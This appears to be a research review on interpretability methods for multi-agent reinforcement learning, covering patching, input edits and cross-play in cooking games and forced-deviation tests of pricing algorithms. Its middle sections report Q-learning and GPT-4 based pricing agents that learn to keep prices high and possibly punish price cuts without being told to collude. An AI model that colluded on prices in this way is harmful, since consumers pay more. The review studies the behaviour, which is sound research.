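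Information that probes can decode from a network doesn't always drive its behavior. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examined language models trained by reinforcement learning to play board games. Probes could read information about the turn perfectly. The researchers then computed the average difference in activations between two groups of inputs and added it to the network's middle layers, a method called steering. Steering did not by itself drive the model's choice of move. Information about the board became decisive only in the late layers.

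Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 do this with policies trained together in a shared environment. Poupart and colleagues propose patching and steering, among other methods, as ways that could help explain learned messages or improve coordination in swarms, but do not test them. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) labels features inside language models trained in a multi-agent setting. One feature responds to words like "our" and "your" when an agent is building an alliance. This label describes when the feature is active. Showing that the feature helps build alliances would require switching it off and measuring what the agent writes and how the other players respond.

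### Inputs unlike anything in training

An edit at any of the three levels can give the network an input or internal state that never occurred in training. Its behaviour may then break down for reasons unrelated to the other agent.

In *Multi-Agent Cooperation via Unsupervised Learning of Joint Intentions* (2023), teams in a *StarCraft* battle game learned a shared code for what they were jointly trying to do. When the researchers replaced the code with an empty one for 100 episodes, the teams did little better than agents acting at random. The researchers conclude that cooperation requires meaningful joint intentions. But if the agents had always received a real code in training, an empty one might have disrupted them even if they made little use of what the code meant. One code appears mostly when all the agents attack, and another when they all move. Swapping these would be a better test,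 because both codes are familiar to the agents and the researchers could check for a particular change in behaviour, such as moving instead of attacking.

Grupen ran a check of this kind on the orientation result. From 100 test episodes with each of five seeds, Grupen found which way each cook usually faced. The tomato-picking cook, for example, mostly faced south or east. Grupen then used the average estimate that the teammate's network produced for the cook's most common direction as the replacement. For comparison, Grupen shifted the same estimate to each of the other directions, including ones the cook rarely faced. Reward dropped in every case, so an unfamiliar orientation value can't explain the collapse.

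However, the check covers only one estimate at a time. "Facing south" is a normal value on its own, but it may be very unusual when the teammate is also estimated to be at the north counter holding a finished soup. Since the replacement stayed the same for the whole episode, such mismatches must have been common. An investigator could avoid them by taking the orientation from another recorded moment when the teammate was in a similar position and holding the same thing.

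Matching the rest of the input can cause a problem of its own, which is behind a long-running dispute in *feature attribution*, the study of how much each input contributes to a network's output. Some researchers draw replacement values from the whole dataset, regardless of the other inputs. Others draw them only from cases that match the inputs they keep. Suppose follower 1 sees both the light and the leader's move but responds only to the light. To score the leader's move, we keep "leader right" and fill in a replacement for the light:

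- If we draw the light from all rounds, the follower goes right 50% of the time, the same as for "leader left". The leader's move correctly gets no credit.
- If we draw it only from rounds in which the leader went right, the light shows right 90% of the time, and so does the follower. The leader's move gets credit for raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, although the network ignores it.

Drawing values from all rounds treats the change as an intervention, but it can combine values that never occur together. Using only matching rounds keeps the input realistic but brings back the correlation the test was meant to remove. For a claim about what the network uses, drawing from all rounds is right, provided the investigator discards combinations the game doesn't allow and reports how unusual the rest are. Matching on the teammate's position, as suggested above, is safe if the network still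 receives the real position, because then only the orientation varies, within a realistic range.

Patching has the same difficulty inside the network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a layer of two numbers whose normal values all lie within a circle. If the circle has radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. The researchers found that three widely used kinds of intervention on language models all produced activations outside the normal range.

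Patched activations that differ from normal ones are harmless if the later layers ignore the difference. They can mislead the investigator if they switch on a pathway that normal inputs never use. Grant and colleagues show that such a pathway can even produce exactly the behaviour the investigator predicted. A successful patch is therefore more convincing if the patched activations also look normal.

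Gleave and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the runner's activations during games against an ordinary blocker, then calculated how likely its activations were against other opponents. The blocker on the ground produced the least likely activations, closely followed by one that moved at random. But blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so strange input alone did not make the runner fail. In a penalty shootout, random or limp opponents won as often as 30–50% of games. An investigator would therefore learn much less about those agents from a collapse after an edit. Before making an edit, an investigator can test the agent against random and limp opponents to find out how well it copes with odd input in general.

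### Cues that cover for each other

The opposite mistake is to find no effect and conclude that the agent ignores its partner. Suppose a cook, B, turns to the dishes when its partner's behaviour suggests that the pot is full. The two cues are that the partner has turned away from the pot and that the partner's hands are empty. B turns to the dishes with probability 0.9 if at least one cue is present and 0.1 if neither is.

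| What the investigator changes | Probability that B turns to the dishes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | – |
| Partner's orientation | 0.9 | 0 |
| Partner's hands | 0.9 | 0 |
| Both | 0.1 | −0.8 |

Each single change suggests that B ignores its partner. In fact, B's behaviour depends heavily on the partner, but either cue is enough.

When Grupen overwrote one estimate at a time in the kitchen, only orientation mattered, but the policy might have been able to use either the teammate's position or what it was holding when the other was overwritten. Overwriting both while leaving orientation intact would test this. The evidence that teammate estimates didn't matter is stronger for the team whose cooks worked separately, because Grupen overwrote all of them together and still found no drop in performance. The retrained policies that relied on soup show that one cue can replace another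 during learning, but because they are different networks, they don't show that the original policies could already use soup as a backup.

An agent may also get backup information about its partner from outside the part of the input that describes the partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained some agents that could see only their own grid square, position, orientation and whatever they were holding, with partners that ranged from reliable to erratic. Without ever seeing a partner, these agents averaged 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for recurrent agents trained with a single partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. They presumably learned about their partners from the results of the partners' work. Agents trained with a full view may not have learned to do this, but hiding the partner from them would not rule out that they had.

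Testing every combination of cues quickly becomes impractical, since 5 cues have 31 combinations and 10 have 1,023. Changing all the cues about the partner together first takes fewer tests. If B's behaviour changes, the investigator can restore them one at a time. In the table, restoring either cue brings the probability back to 0.9, which shows that each is sufficient, though neither is necessary. If B's behaviour doesn't change, the investigator should check for remaining traces of the partner, such as the number of onions in the pot.

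Changing many cues at once makes an unrealistic input more likely. Taking all the replacement values from a single recorded moment keeps the partner's position, orientation and hands consistent with each other. The values also have to fit the current kitchen, so they can't place the partner where B is standing. If B has a recurrent state, the investigator has to continue the replacement for many steps or patch that state as well.

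## Forcing an action and following the response: pricing algorithms

Editing an agent's input shows how it reacts at the next step. To see what happens after that, an investigator can override the other agent's action in the running game, let both frozen policies continue, and compare the result with an undisturbed run from the same point. This test, called a forced deviation, measures a total effect, which here includes whatever the deviating agent does once its own policy resumes.

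Economists have used forced deviations to study whether pricing algorithms learn to collude. Two firms can both keep their prices high if each would answer a price cut with a cut of its own, making undercutting unprofitable. When researchers forced one trained algorithm to cut its price, the other soon did the same, and then both prices recovered. Economists have debated since 2020 whether this response is a punishment.

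### A forced price cut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that sell similar products and set their prices at the same time in every period. Each unit costs 1 to make. The Nash price, which is each firm's best price for a single period when the other firm also charges it, is about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93. The firms could choose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97.

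An agent trained by Q-learning sets each firm's price. The agent keeps a table of values Q(s, p), which estimate the long-run profit from charging price p in state s. The state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states and 3,375 values. After each period, the agent updates the value it has just used:

Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [ profit + δ max Q(s′, p′) ],

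where s′ is the new state and the maximum is over the next price p′. The learning rate α, here 0.15, determines how much each new result changes the estimate, and the discount factor δ is 0.95. The agents begin by choosing prices at random and gradually switch to the price with the highest value. Training stopped once neither agent's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods.

Over 1,000 training sessions, the agents' profits ended up on average 85% of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level. These profits alone don't establish collusion, because the agents might have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one agent to charge, for one period, the price that would maximize its profit in that period. Both agents then followed their learned policies.

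The rival cut its price in the next period, and both prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lowered the deviating agent's discounted profit. Suppose both agents had been charging 1.78, which earns each 0.32 per period. Cutting to 1.62 raises the deviating agent's profit by about 0.03 for one period. The rival then drops to about 1.54. If the deviating agent also charges about 1.54, it earns about 0.07 less in that period than it did at 1.78, which is more than it gained from the cut.

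The rival's first reply is a direct response to the deviation, because the deviating agent's price is the only part of the rival's input that has changed. From the next period on, both prices in the rival's input may differ from their usual values, and its behaviour depends partly on its own earlier reply.

Calvano and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned to punish price cuts. After a small cut, both agents cut their prices further before raising them again. They argued that this makes sense as punishment but would be odd in a system that mechanically returned to its resting point. Agents trained without the means or motive to punish also charged much lower prices. With δ at 0.35, for instance, the profit gain fell from 85% to 16%.

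### The same pattern without punishment

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that aggressive price wars follow when one agent raises its price, much as they do after a price cut. The rival benefits from a price rise, so it has no obvious reason to retaliate. Some agents settled on outcomes worse than the Nash outcome and penalised moves away from them. Epivent and Lambin note that an equilibrium can include this behaviour, but it differs from the usual account of how human cartels work.

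Agents can also produce the punishment pattern without having a collusive equilibrium. In *Artificial Collusion* (2022), den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel give an example with only two prices, high and low. Each firm's choice depends on the previous period's prices:

| Own last price, rival's last price | Firm 1 charges | Firm 2 charges |
|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | High |
| High, low | High | Low |
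| Low, high | Low | High |
| Low, low | High | High |

Both firms normally charge the high price. If we force firm 1 to charge the low price once, both firms charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. Firm 1 loses from this deviation whenever δ is above 0.2653. This result looks just like the one from the test on the trained agents, but firm 2 could charge the low price in every period and firm 1 would never respond. That would raise firm 2's profit from 0.3375 to 0.3679 per period, so firm 2's policy isn't a best reply to firm 1's.

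Forcing firm 2 to cut its price would reveal the problem, because firm 1 would keep charging the high price and firm 2 would profit from the cut. An investigator should therefore force each agent to deviate in turn and report the results separately.

den Boer and colleagues also object to the use of averages. An average price path that falls and then recovers could hide many sessions that followed some other path. When they trained agents on the two-price game, about 43% of sessions ended in an equilibrium with a punishment strategy, yet both agents charged the high price about 75% of the time. Some of the high prices must therefore have had another cause.

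A price cut can appear to be punished even when the rival can't observe it. In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud (2021) trained agents that saw only their own last price, in a market with five prices and closely competing products, and they still learned to charge high prices. When Courthoud forced one agent to cut its price, the rival couldn't see the cut and kept its price the same. The deviating agent then did what Courthoud calls self-punishment: it cut its price further before returning to the original level, and earned less in the meantime.

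It comes from how the agents explore. Late in training, an agent rarely tries two unusual prices in a row. After trying a lower price once, it goes back to its learned policy, which reacts to that lower price with an even lower one. The agent therefore learns that cutting its price leads to low profits, and almost never finds out what would happen if it made a small cut and kept it.

An investigator who recorded only the deviating agent's profit would mistake this for retaliation. Recording both agents' prices shows who reacted. In Calvano and colleagues' market, the rival did cut its price, and the deviating agent's low price was a sensible reply. With the rival at 1.54, the deviating agent would have earned about 0.20 in that period by going straight back to 1.78, compared with about 0.25 by matching the rival's price.

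Courthoud then retrained one agent while keeping the other's policy fixed. The retrained agent found a more profitable strategy, both in the version where agents saw only their own prices and in the original market. Retraining against a rival that always charged the Nash price brought no such gain. The original agents' prices had therefore stayed high partly because neither agent had found the best way to exploit the other.

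### Genuine and spurious collusion

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, distinguish *genuine* collusion, in which agents keep prices high because undercutting would bring retaliation, from *spurious* collusion, in which they keep prices high because they have not learned that undercutting is profitable. They argue that which kind arises depends largely on how agents explore during training.

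The market had two identical products. Each unit cost 1, and customers would pay up to 2. Some agents explored by choosing prices at random, less and less often as training went on. Others began with unrealistically high estimates of what every price would earn. An agent of the second kind tries a price, earns less than it estimated, lowers that estimate and moves on to another price. It repeats this until its estimates match what it earns.

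The researchers first tested agents with no memory of past prices, which can't punish other agents, so any high prices must be a mistake. Agents that explored at random nearly always settled on about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while those that began with high estimates settled on much higher prices. The same difference appeared when agents could remember the last prices but gave little weight to future profit.

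With random exploration, agents that had memory and cared about the future reached more than 80% of monopoly profit. Forced deviations set off punishments among these agents, but not among the agents whose high prices could only be a mistake. Calvano and colleagues conclude that the collusion under random exploration is genuine.

The comparison shows that random exploration keeps agents from making an obvious error when the best strategy is simple. Learning when to undercut a rival that reacts to past prices is harder, and Courthoud's retraining suggests that agents can still miss profitable strategies in that case.

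Calvano and colleagues also reply to Epivent and Lambin, arguing that punishing price rises is compatible with genuine collusion because some textbook strategies do it too. In a *grim trigger* strategy, for example, a firm responds to any departure from the agreed price by charging the Nash price forever. Calvano and colleagues still find it puzzling that agents would learn to punish a rise through trial and error, and they call for more research.

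### An audit of 1,024 frozen pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, later ran the main tests from this dispute on a single set of trained agents and added several new controls. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the market with 15 prices, for two million periods each, and then switched off learning and exploration. The pairs averaged 0.67 on a collusion index that is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price.

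The original result held up. After a forced price cut, the rival's price fell in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and in 1,006 pairs both agents returned to their earlier prices or to the same repeating cycle. Counting pair by pair answers den Boer and colleagues' worry that the average might not reflect what happens in individual pairs.

The researchers then forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level for one period. In 960 pairs, the rival's price fell from an average of 1.78 to about 1.51, and then recovered. This result agrees with Epivent and Lambin's earlier finding and rules out the explanation that the agents punish only price cuts. They could still be punishing any change from the usual prices.

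#### Why the return shows so little

With both policies frozen and no randomness, the last two prices determine the next two, so we can draw an arrow from each of the 225 states to the state that follows it. Because the number of states is finite, the pair must eventually return to a state it has already visited. From then on, it stays at the same prices or repeats the same cycle. That final state or cycle is an *attractor*, and the states that lead to it form its *basin*.

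Lopes de Moraes and De Losso followed the arrows from every state. In 914 pairs (89%), every state led to the same attractor. Such a pair returns to its usual prices after any change to either price, whether a cut or a rise. We therefore learn nothing about why the agents respond as they do from seeing the pair recover after a price cut.

To see how much of the recovery came from training, the researchers ran the same test on pairs of agents whose tables they had filled with random values:

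| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in which the pair returned exactly | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average steps to return | 5.14 | 14.08 |
| Average number of attractors | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Share of states in the largest basin | 99.3% | 77.5% |

Untrained tables returned to their earlier prices in most tests. Training made the return more reliable and much faster, and moved the attractors to higher prices. Testing only the trained agents would not have shown that a 70% return rate was possible without learning.

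A single attractor isn't evidence against punishment, however. In den Boer and colleagues' game with two prices, a firm playing *win-stay, lose-shift* charges the high price if both firms charged the same price last time, and the low price if they charged different ones. When both firms play it, a forced cut by either is followed by one period of low prices and then a return to high ones. Every state leads to high prices, so there is only one attractor. This is still an equilibrium with punishment at δ = 0.95. Two grim trigger firms also punish cuts, but they never return to high prices. Punishment and a return to high prices can therefore each occur without the other.

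Calvano and colleagues reported in 2020 that 92% of their sessions returned to the long-run prices from every possible state. They took this as a sign that the agents had learned to restart cooperation after any disruption. The audit doesn't contradict this finding, but it shows that we need other evidence to determine the purpose of the price cuts between the disruption and the return.

#### Opponents that really punish

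Lopes de Moraes and De Losso next replaced each agent's partner with simple programmed opponents. One used grim trigger, so an agent that undercut it even once would face low prices from then on. Of the 2,048 trained agents, 1,577 undercut it within four periods and never went back to cooperating.

If the opening prices in this test are random, a grim trigger opponent may treat them as a deviation and charge the Nash price immediately. It then behaves exactly like an opponent that always charges the Nash price, so comparing the two shows nothing. The researchers avoided this by starting every test as if both firms had just charged a cooperative price.

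They conclude that the agents have no working model of their opponent. But the only input to an agent's frozen table is the last two prices, so until a grim trigger opponent retaliates, the agent can't distinguish it from one that always charges a high price. The agent has to make the same opening move against both. The starting prices may also have been unfamiliar, if the agent had settled on different ones with its training partner. The test does show that most agents would not keep cooperating with an opponent that was ready to enforce cooperation.

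The researchers also tested whether a table with 225 states can hold a punishment strategy by building two such strategies by hand. One charged the Nash price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold, and otherwise cooperated. The other was a version of grim trigger that used its own last price to remember that it was already punishing. Against a programmed rival that cut its price for five periods, the first punished for exactly five periods and the second never stopped. The size of the trained agents' tables therefore doesn't explain why they failed to behave this way.

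It would also be useful to run the other tests on these built strategies, since they are known to punish and would show what result each test gives in that case. For example, two copies of the first strategy would take turns charging the low price forever after a single forced cut. They would fail the return test that nearly all the trained pairs passed.

#### Partners from other training runs

An agent that has learned a general strategy for colluding should be able to collude with agents from other training runs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this by re-pairing the frozen agents at random, 2,000 times. The collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It was still only 0.138 when both agents had settled on the same price in their original pairs, so disagreement about which price to charge doesn't explain the drop.

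Calvano and colleagues had tried something similar in 2020 but let the agents keep learning. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then rose again as the agents adapted to each other. Freezing the policies separates what the agents learned with their old partners from what they learn with their new ones.

The audit shows that the coordination is specific to the original pair. It doesn't rule out that the partners were punishing each other, because two agents could also learn a punishment scheme that works only between them. If two agents that hadn't learned together were paired, each might treat the other's ordinary behaviour as a deviation, and they could end up cutting prices in response to each other's cuts.

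#### The best possible deviation

Perhaps the most important test is whether the forced price cut is profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso first repeated the original calculation and found that the cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92%. The deviating agent gained 0.035 on average in the first period but lost 0.208 afterwards.

The forced cut is only one of many ways to deviate, though. The agent makes it once and then goes back to its old policy. A firm that wanted to exploit its rival could plan its next move around the rival's reaction, and keep doing so. To find the best such plan, the researchers treated the rival's frozen policy as part of the environment. If r(s) is the rival's price in state s, the most the agent can earn from that state is

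V(s) = max [ profit(p, r(s)) + δ V(p, r(s)) ],

where the maximum is over the agent's own price p, and (p, r(s)) is the next state. A standard method called dynamic programming solves this equation exactly for all 225 states.

The best plan earned 17.5% more than the agent's learned policy on average, and 93.7% more at most. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were doing the best they could, and only one pair consisted of two such agents. The response to a price cut therefore makes a single cut unprofitable, but not a well-planned series of price changes. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that prices stay high because neither agent tries such a series. Courthoud's explanation of why agents rarely test long deviations supports this.

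### What counts as punishment

Whether the agents punish each other depends on how strictly we define punishment. Most pairs qualify if the rival's response only has to make a price cut unprofitable, but few do if the response has to single out undercutting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso use a stricter standard from game theory, under which the response must make every deviation unprofitable, and only one pair meets it.

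The strict standard suits the question of whether prices are in equilibrium, but it is a demanding test of whether one agent affects the other's behaviour. In 99% of pairs, the rival lowered its price after the other agent was forced to cut its own, so the rival clearly responds. The dispute is about why it learned to respond this way.

This response may come from the agents' starting estimates and have little to do with deterrence. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that the best price against a rival that chooses at random is 1.58, and the agents begin training with estimates that favour this price in every state. Once the agents settle into a routine, they rarely visit other states, so their estimates for those states may stay close to where they started. If so, a forced change of either kind would move the rival's price from about 1.78 to near 1.58. In the 2020 experiment the rival's price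 fell to about 1.54, whereas choosing at random from the 15 prices would have given 1.70 on average.

This is only a conjecture, and Calvano and colleagues offer a reason to doubt it. Each value in their tables received about 20 updates from random exploration alone, after which the initial estimate makes up only 3% of the value. But many of those updates happened while the rival was also choosing mostly at random, so they may have left the agent with much the same values as it started with. Training agents from several starting tables and comparing how they respond to a forced price cut would help settle the question.

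A later result in the audit fits the conjecture. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso gave agents more prices to choose from without training them for longer. With 100 prices, the collusion index fell to 0.24, and almost every pair ended up at the same level. They think coordination broke down because the agents had too many states to explore. But that index corresponds to a price of 1.58, so these agents may hardly have moved from their initial estimates.

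The gain from the best deviation also depends on training. Unlike the 2020 study, the main audit stopped training after a fixed number of periods and restarted the game every 10,000 periods. The researchers therefore trained five more pairs without restarts, using the original stopping rule. The average gain from the best deviation was 10.4%, down from 17.5% in the main audit. A single price cut still wasn't profitable in any of the five pairs. Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and the test doesn't show whether longer training would reduce the gain further.

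Even 10.4% is hard to reconcile with the 2020 results. Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their sessions both agents played a best reply to each other along the usual path, and that agents gave up only 0.2% of their profit on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation changed one move at a time and then returned to the learned policy. Calvano and colleagues describe it as a comparison with the best reply to the rival's policy, which sounds closer to the audit's method. Running both calculations on the same tables would show whether the difference comes from the method or the training.

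### Agents that set continuous prices

The audit covers only lookup tables. When an agent can charge any price within a range, an investigator cannot follow every state to its attractor, but can still force price changes or re-pair agents.

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested a more modern agent in the same market. A neural network sets the price, and each update also changes what the agent does at nearby prices, so it learns faster. After 50,000 periods, profits averaged about 30% of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level, while choosing prices at random would have reached about 40%. Profits varied widely across the 100 training runs.

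Frick froze the policies, removed their randomness and gave each pair of agents 50 periods to settle. One agent then had to charge the best price for a single period, and Frick compared its profit over 100 periods with that of an undisturbed run. The deviation was unprofitable in 36% of tests. In the others it usually raised profit very little, and the median gain over all the tests was 0.003%. When Frick repeated the unprofitable deviations for five periods in a row, 83% remained unprofitable.

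A deviation can be unprofitable even without collusion. After only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash level, 41% of deviations were unprofitable, a larger share than at the end of training. An agent that already charges close to the best price for the current period has little to gain from changing it, whether or not its rival would retaliate. The test is therefore informative only when prices are high. Frick's graphs of punishment include only the runs in which the deviation was unprofitable, so they don't describe a typical run.

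A return to the old prices is more informative here than it was in the audit. Frick's pairs had one or two resting points. In one pair with two, the agents returned to high prices after small deviations, but after larger ones they moved to prices near the Nash level and stayed there. The outcome depended on the size of the deviation, which can't happen when every state leads to the same resting point. However, this too could be a feature of how two policies fit together, and Frick didn't compute the best possible deviation. Doing so for a continuous policy would require an approximation, such as retraining one agent against the other's frozen network, as Courthoud did.

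### Pricing agents built on language models

Firms can also ask a large language model to set their prices. These agents need no training in the market and explain their decisions in text, which an investigator can also change. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of agents based on GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods. In each period, the model received the recent prices, its own profits, and the plans and insights it had written in the previous period.

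The agents soon charged more than the Nash price, though their instructions said nothing about colluding. Prices were higher when the instructions stressed long-run profit than when they mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. The researchers later also found high prices with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

To test whether worries about price wars kept prices high, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to an early period and replaced one agent's plans with a sentence such as a warning against drastic price cuts. They also erased its insights, in case these contradicted the new plan. The agent then charged substantially more than it had without the change. Plans about undercutting and exploration had the opposite effect. An agent's written plans therefore affect the price it charges next.

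The size of this effect in ordinary runs is less clear. Of the 88,419 sentences the agents wrote in their plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. An implanted sentence that makes up the agent's whole plan probably has more influence than the same sentence among many others. Deleting only the sentences about price wars from plans the agents wrote themselves would show how much those sentences had mattered.

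The evidence that these agents punish each other is weaker because it comes from recorded prices. Fish and colleagues found that an agent tended to lower or raise its price after its rival did the same, with the effect fading over several periods. They describe this as consistent with rewards and punishments. But an agent that matched its rival's price would produce a similar pattern, and so could two agents gradually moving towards the same price.

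Because the researchers can rewind a run, an investigator could test the agent's response directly. The investigator could return to a chosen period, change only the rival's last price in the record that the agent reads, and ask the model for a new price many times, since its answers vary. Trying both a cut and a rise would show whether the agent reacts to them differently. Letting the game continue after a forced cut would then show whether the cut is profitable. The investigator might also find further deviations to test in the agent's written plans.

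## Replacing the other agent's whole policy

An investigator can replace the partner's policy for a whole episode, keep the responding agent B frozen, and measure how B's behaviour and the joint result change. This test is coarser than forcing a few actions, but it needs no access to either network and can show whether B's behaviour works with partners other than the one it trained with.

### Choosing a replacement

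The new partner can be random, scripted or separately trained. Suppose B carries dishes and its partner A loads onions. If a cook that moves at random replaces A, the pots stay nearly empty and the team earns almost nothing. The team needed A's work, but B may never have responded to A.

A scripted cook can help separate these. The investigator could write one that loads onions at A's usual rate but pauses at different moments. If B's trips for dishes shift to match the new timing, B is responding to its partner, either directly or through the state of the pot. If B still goes at the old times and stands beside an unfinished soup, it has probably learned a fixed sequence that suited A.

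A partner from a separate training run is usually competent but has different habits. Researchers call a game between agents from separate runs *cross-play*, and a game between agents that trained together *self-play*. Comparing the two shows how much of a team's success depends on its agents having trained together.

### Joint policy correlation

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turned this comparison into a measure called joint policy correlation. They trained several pairs of agents in the same way, changing only the random seed, and then let every player 1 play with every player 2. The results form a square table, with the original pairs on the diagonal. If D is the average score on the diagonal and O the average score elsewhere, the proportional loss from re-pairing is

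R = (D − O) / D.

The experiments used three games in which agents see only part of a grid. In laser tag, an agent earns a point by hitting the other twice with a light beam. In gathering, agents collect apples. In pathfind, both agents earn a point when both have reached their destinations. The reported scores are the sum of both agents' points.

| Game | Trained together (D) | Re-paired (O) | Loss (R) |
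|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 60.7% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

The paper reports 62.5% for the middle map, but its average scores give 60.7%. Lanctot and colleagues presume that re-pairing lowered scores only slightly in the last two games because those games don't require coordination. Training agents against a mixture of partner policies reduced the loss on the largest laser tag map to 15.0%.

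A large drop in score doesn't show what went wrong. In laser tag, the combined score counts successful tags, which could become rarer because the agents no longer find each other or because each had learned to aim where its old partner usually went. Distinguishing these causes would require recordings of play or a test that changes one action.

With more than two players, the investigator computes R separately for each player, since re-pairing may hurt one more than another. The number of mixed teams grows quickly with the number of players. Five training runs of a four-player game give 5⁴ − 5 = 620 mixed teams, so the investigator would usually test a sample. The percentage is hard to interpret when scores can be negative, and many later papers report the plain difference D − O.

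Agents that differ only in their random seed may be more alike than agents from different developers. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* by changing details of a training program, such as its learning rate schedule and network size. Of 22 versions, they kept the 11 whose agents played well with their own partners. Agents scored 4.89 on average when re-paired within a version and 4.85 across versions. This supports the usual practice of varying only the seed, but the researchers wrote all the versions themselves and tested only one training method in one game. Partners trained with a different algorithm could differ more.

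### Reacting to a partner and fitting a partner

"Coordination" can mean either reacting to what a partner is doing now or keeping a fixed role that fits the partner the agent trained with. Either can produce a high score in self-play.

A lever game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows a fixed role in its simplest form. Two players each chose one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. Matching earned them 1 point on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth. Agents that trained together settled on one of the 1-point levers and always matched, though neither could react to the other. If separately trained agents each settle on one of those nine levers at random, they match only one time in nine.

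Hu and colleagues also trained agents to play Hanabi, in which players see each other's cards but not their own and can give a limited number of hints about colours or numbers. Agents scored 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners but only 2.52 with new partners. Players can hardly score near the maximum without using their partners' hints, so these agents were almost certainly reacting to each other. But they had learned meanings for the hints that only their training partners shared. One agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

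To discourage such codes, Hu and colleagues relabelled the colours at random for each agent during training. The agents still scored 23.93 in self-play, and their score when re-paired rose to 15.32, closing about 60% of the gap. So much of the original drop in score seems to have come from private colour codes.

An agent can also work with any partner while ignoring the partner's choices. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button has its own pair of bulbs and lights the odd-numbered one for one animal and the even-numbered one for the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random guessed correctly with every partner. Making Alice press a different button would light a different bulb but wouldn't change this Bob's guess.

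*PopGen* (2026) describes an agent trained to play a cooking game with a deliberately varied set of partners. The agent coped with new partners and seemed to react to them, taking on different jobs depending on which unfamiliar partner it met.

| | Works with a new partner | Fails with a new partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Reacts to changed actions** | The *PopGen* cook, which changes jobs to suit its partner | The Hanabi agent, which follows hints in a private code |
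| **Doesn't react to changed actions** | The Bob trained with a random Alice | The lever player, which always picks the same lever |

Re-pairing determines B's column, and changing one of the partner's actions, either in B's input or in the running game, determines its row. Bob's and the lever player's rows are clear from the rules and scores, but the evidence is less direct for the Hanabi agent and the cook. Hu and colleagues counted which actions followed which hints in recorded games, and the cook's change of jobs was seen only when the whole partner was replaced. Changing a single hint or move would confirm the row for both agents. The audited pricing agents belong with the Hanabi agent because they responded to a forced price cut but mostly stopped colluding when re-paired.

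The columns also depend on which new partners the investigator tries. In *PopGen*'s tests, agents trained by self-play scored zero with their worst partner in two of the games, so it helps to report the lowest score alongside the average.

### Unfamiliar partners and unfamiliar situations

Re-paired agents can fail even when their conventions don't clash. Gessler and colleagues trained ten other pairs on the button game, each Bob with a single Alice. The lit bulb always identified the animal, so the players didn't need to agree on a convention. These Bobs still often guessed wrong with a new Alice, because she pressed buttons that lit bulbs they had rarely seen.

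Earlier tests in *Overcooked* had suggested that trained cooks were fragile in this way. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) put cooks into situations with one clearly right response and a partner whose behaviour the researchers controlled. The cook should take over the work of a partner that stood still or moved at random, take an ingredient from a counter if the partner blocked the dispenser, and move out of the way of a partner carrying soup. No agent trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65% on the tests.

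Average reward with other partners often led to a different conclusion than the test scores did. Starting training episodes from situations in human games raised the test scores but left average reward unchanged or lower, so an investigator who measured only reward would have missed the improvement.

Knott and colleagues intended some of the tests to require memory, since a cook can recognise an idle partner only by watching it for a while. Yet a hand-built planning agent with almost no memory passed 75% of them. A cook that always does the most useful available job will take over from an idle partner without recognising that it is idle, so passing such a test is weak evidence that an agent models its partner.

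Gessler and colleagues then measured how much unfamiliar situations contribute to failures in the original *Overcooked*. They recorded games between separately trained cooks, saved every tenth state, and trained each cook with its original partner from those states. Cooks from different pairs never trained together, so they could not form shared conventions by playing with each other. In the three layouts where re-pairing had hurt performance the most, the gap between self-play and cross-play fell from 118 to 71, from 61 to 8 and from 104 to 44.

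Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the difficulty in *Overcooked* comes from unfamiliar situations. The layout where the gap nearly disappeared supports this most clearly. In the layout where the gap fell to 71, much of the loss remains unexplained.

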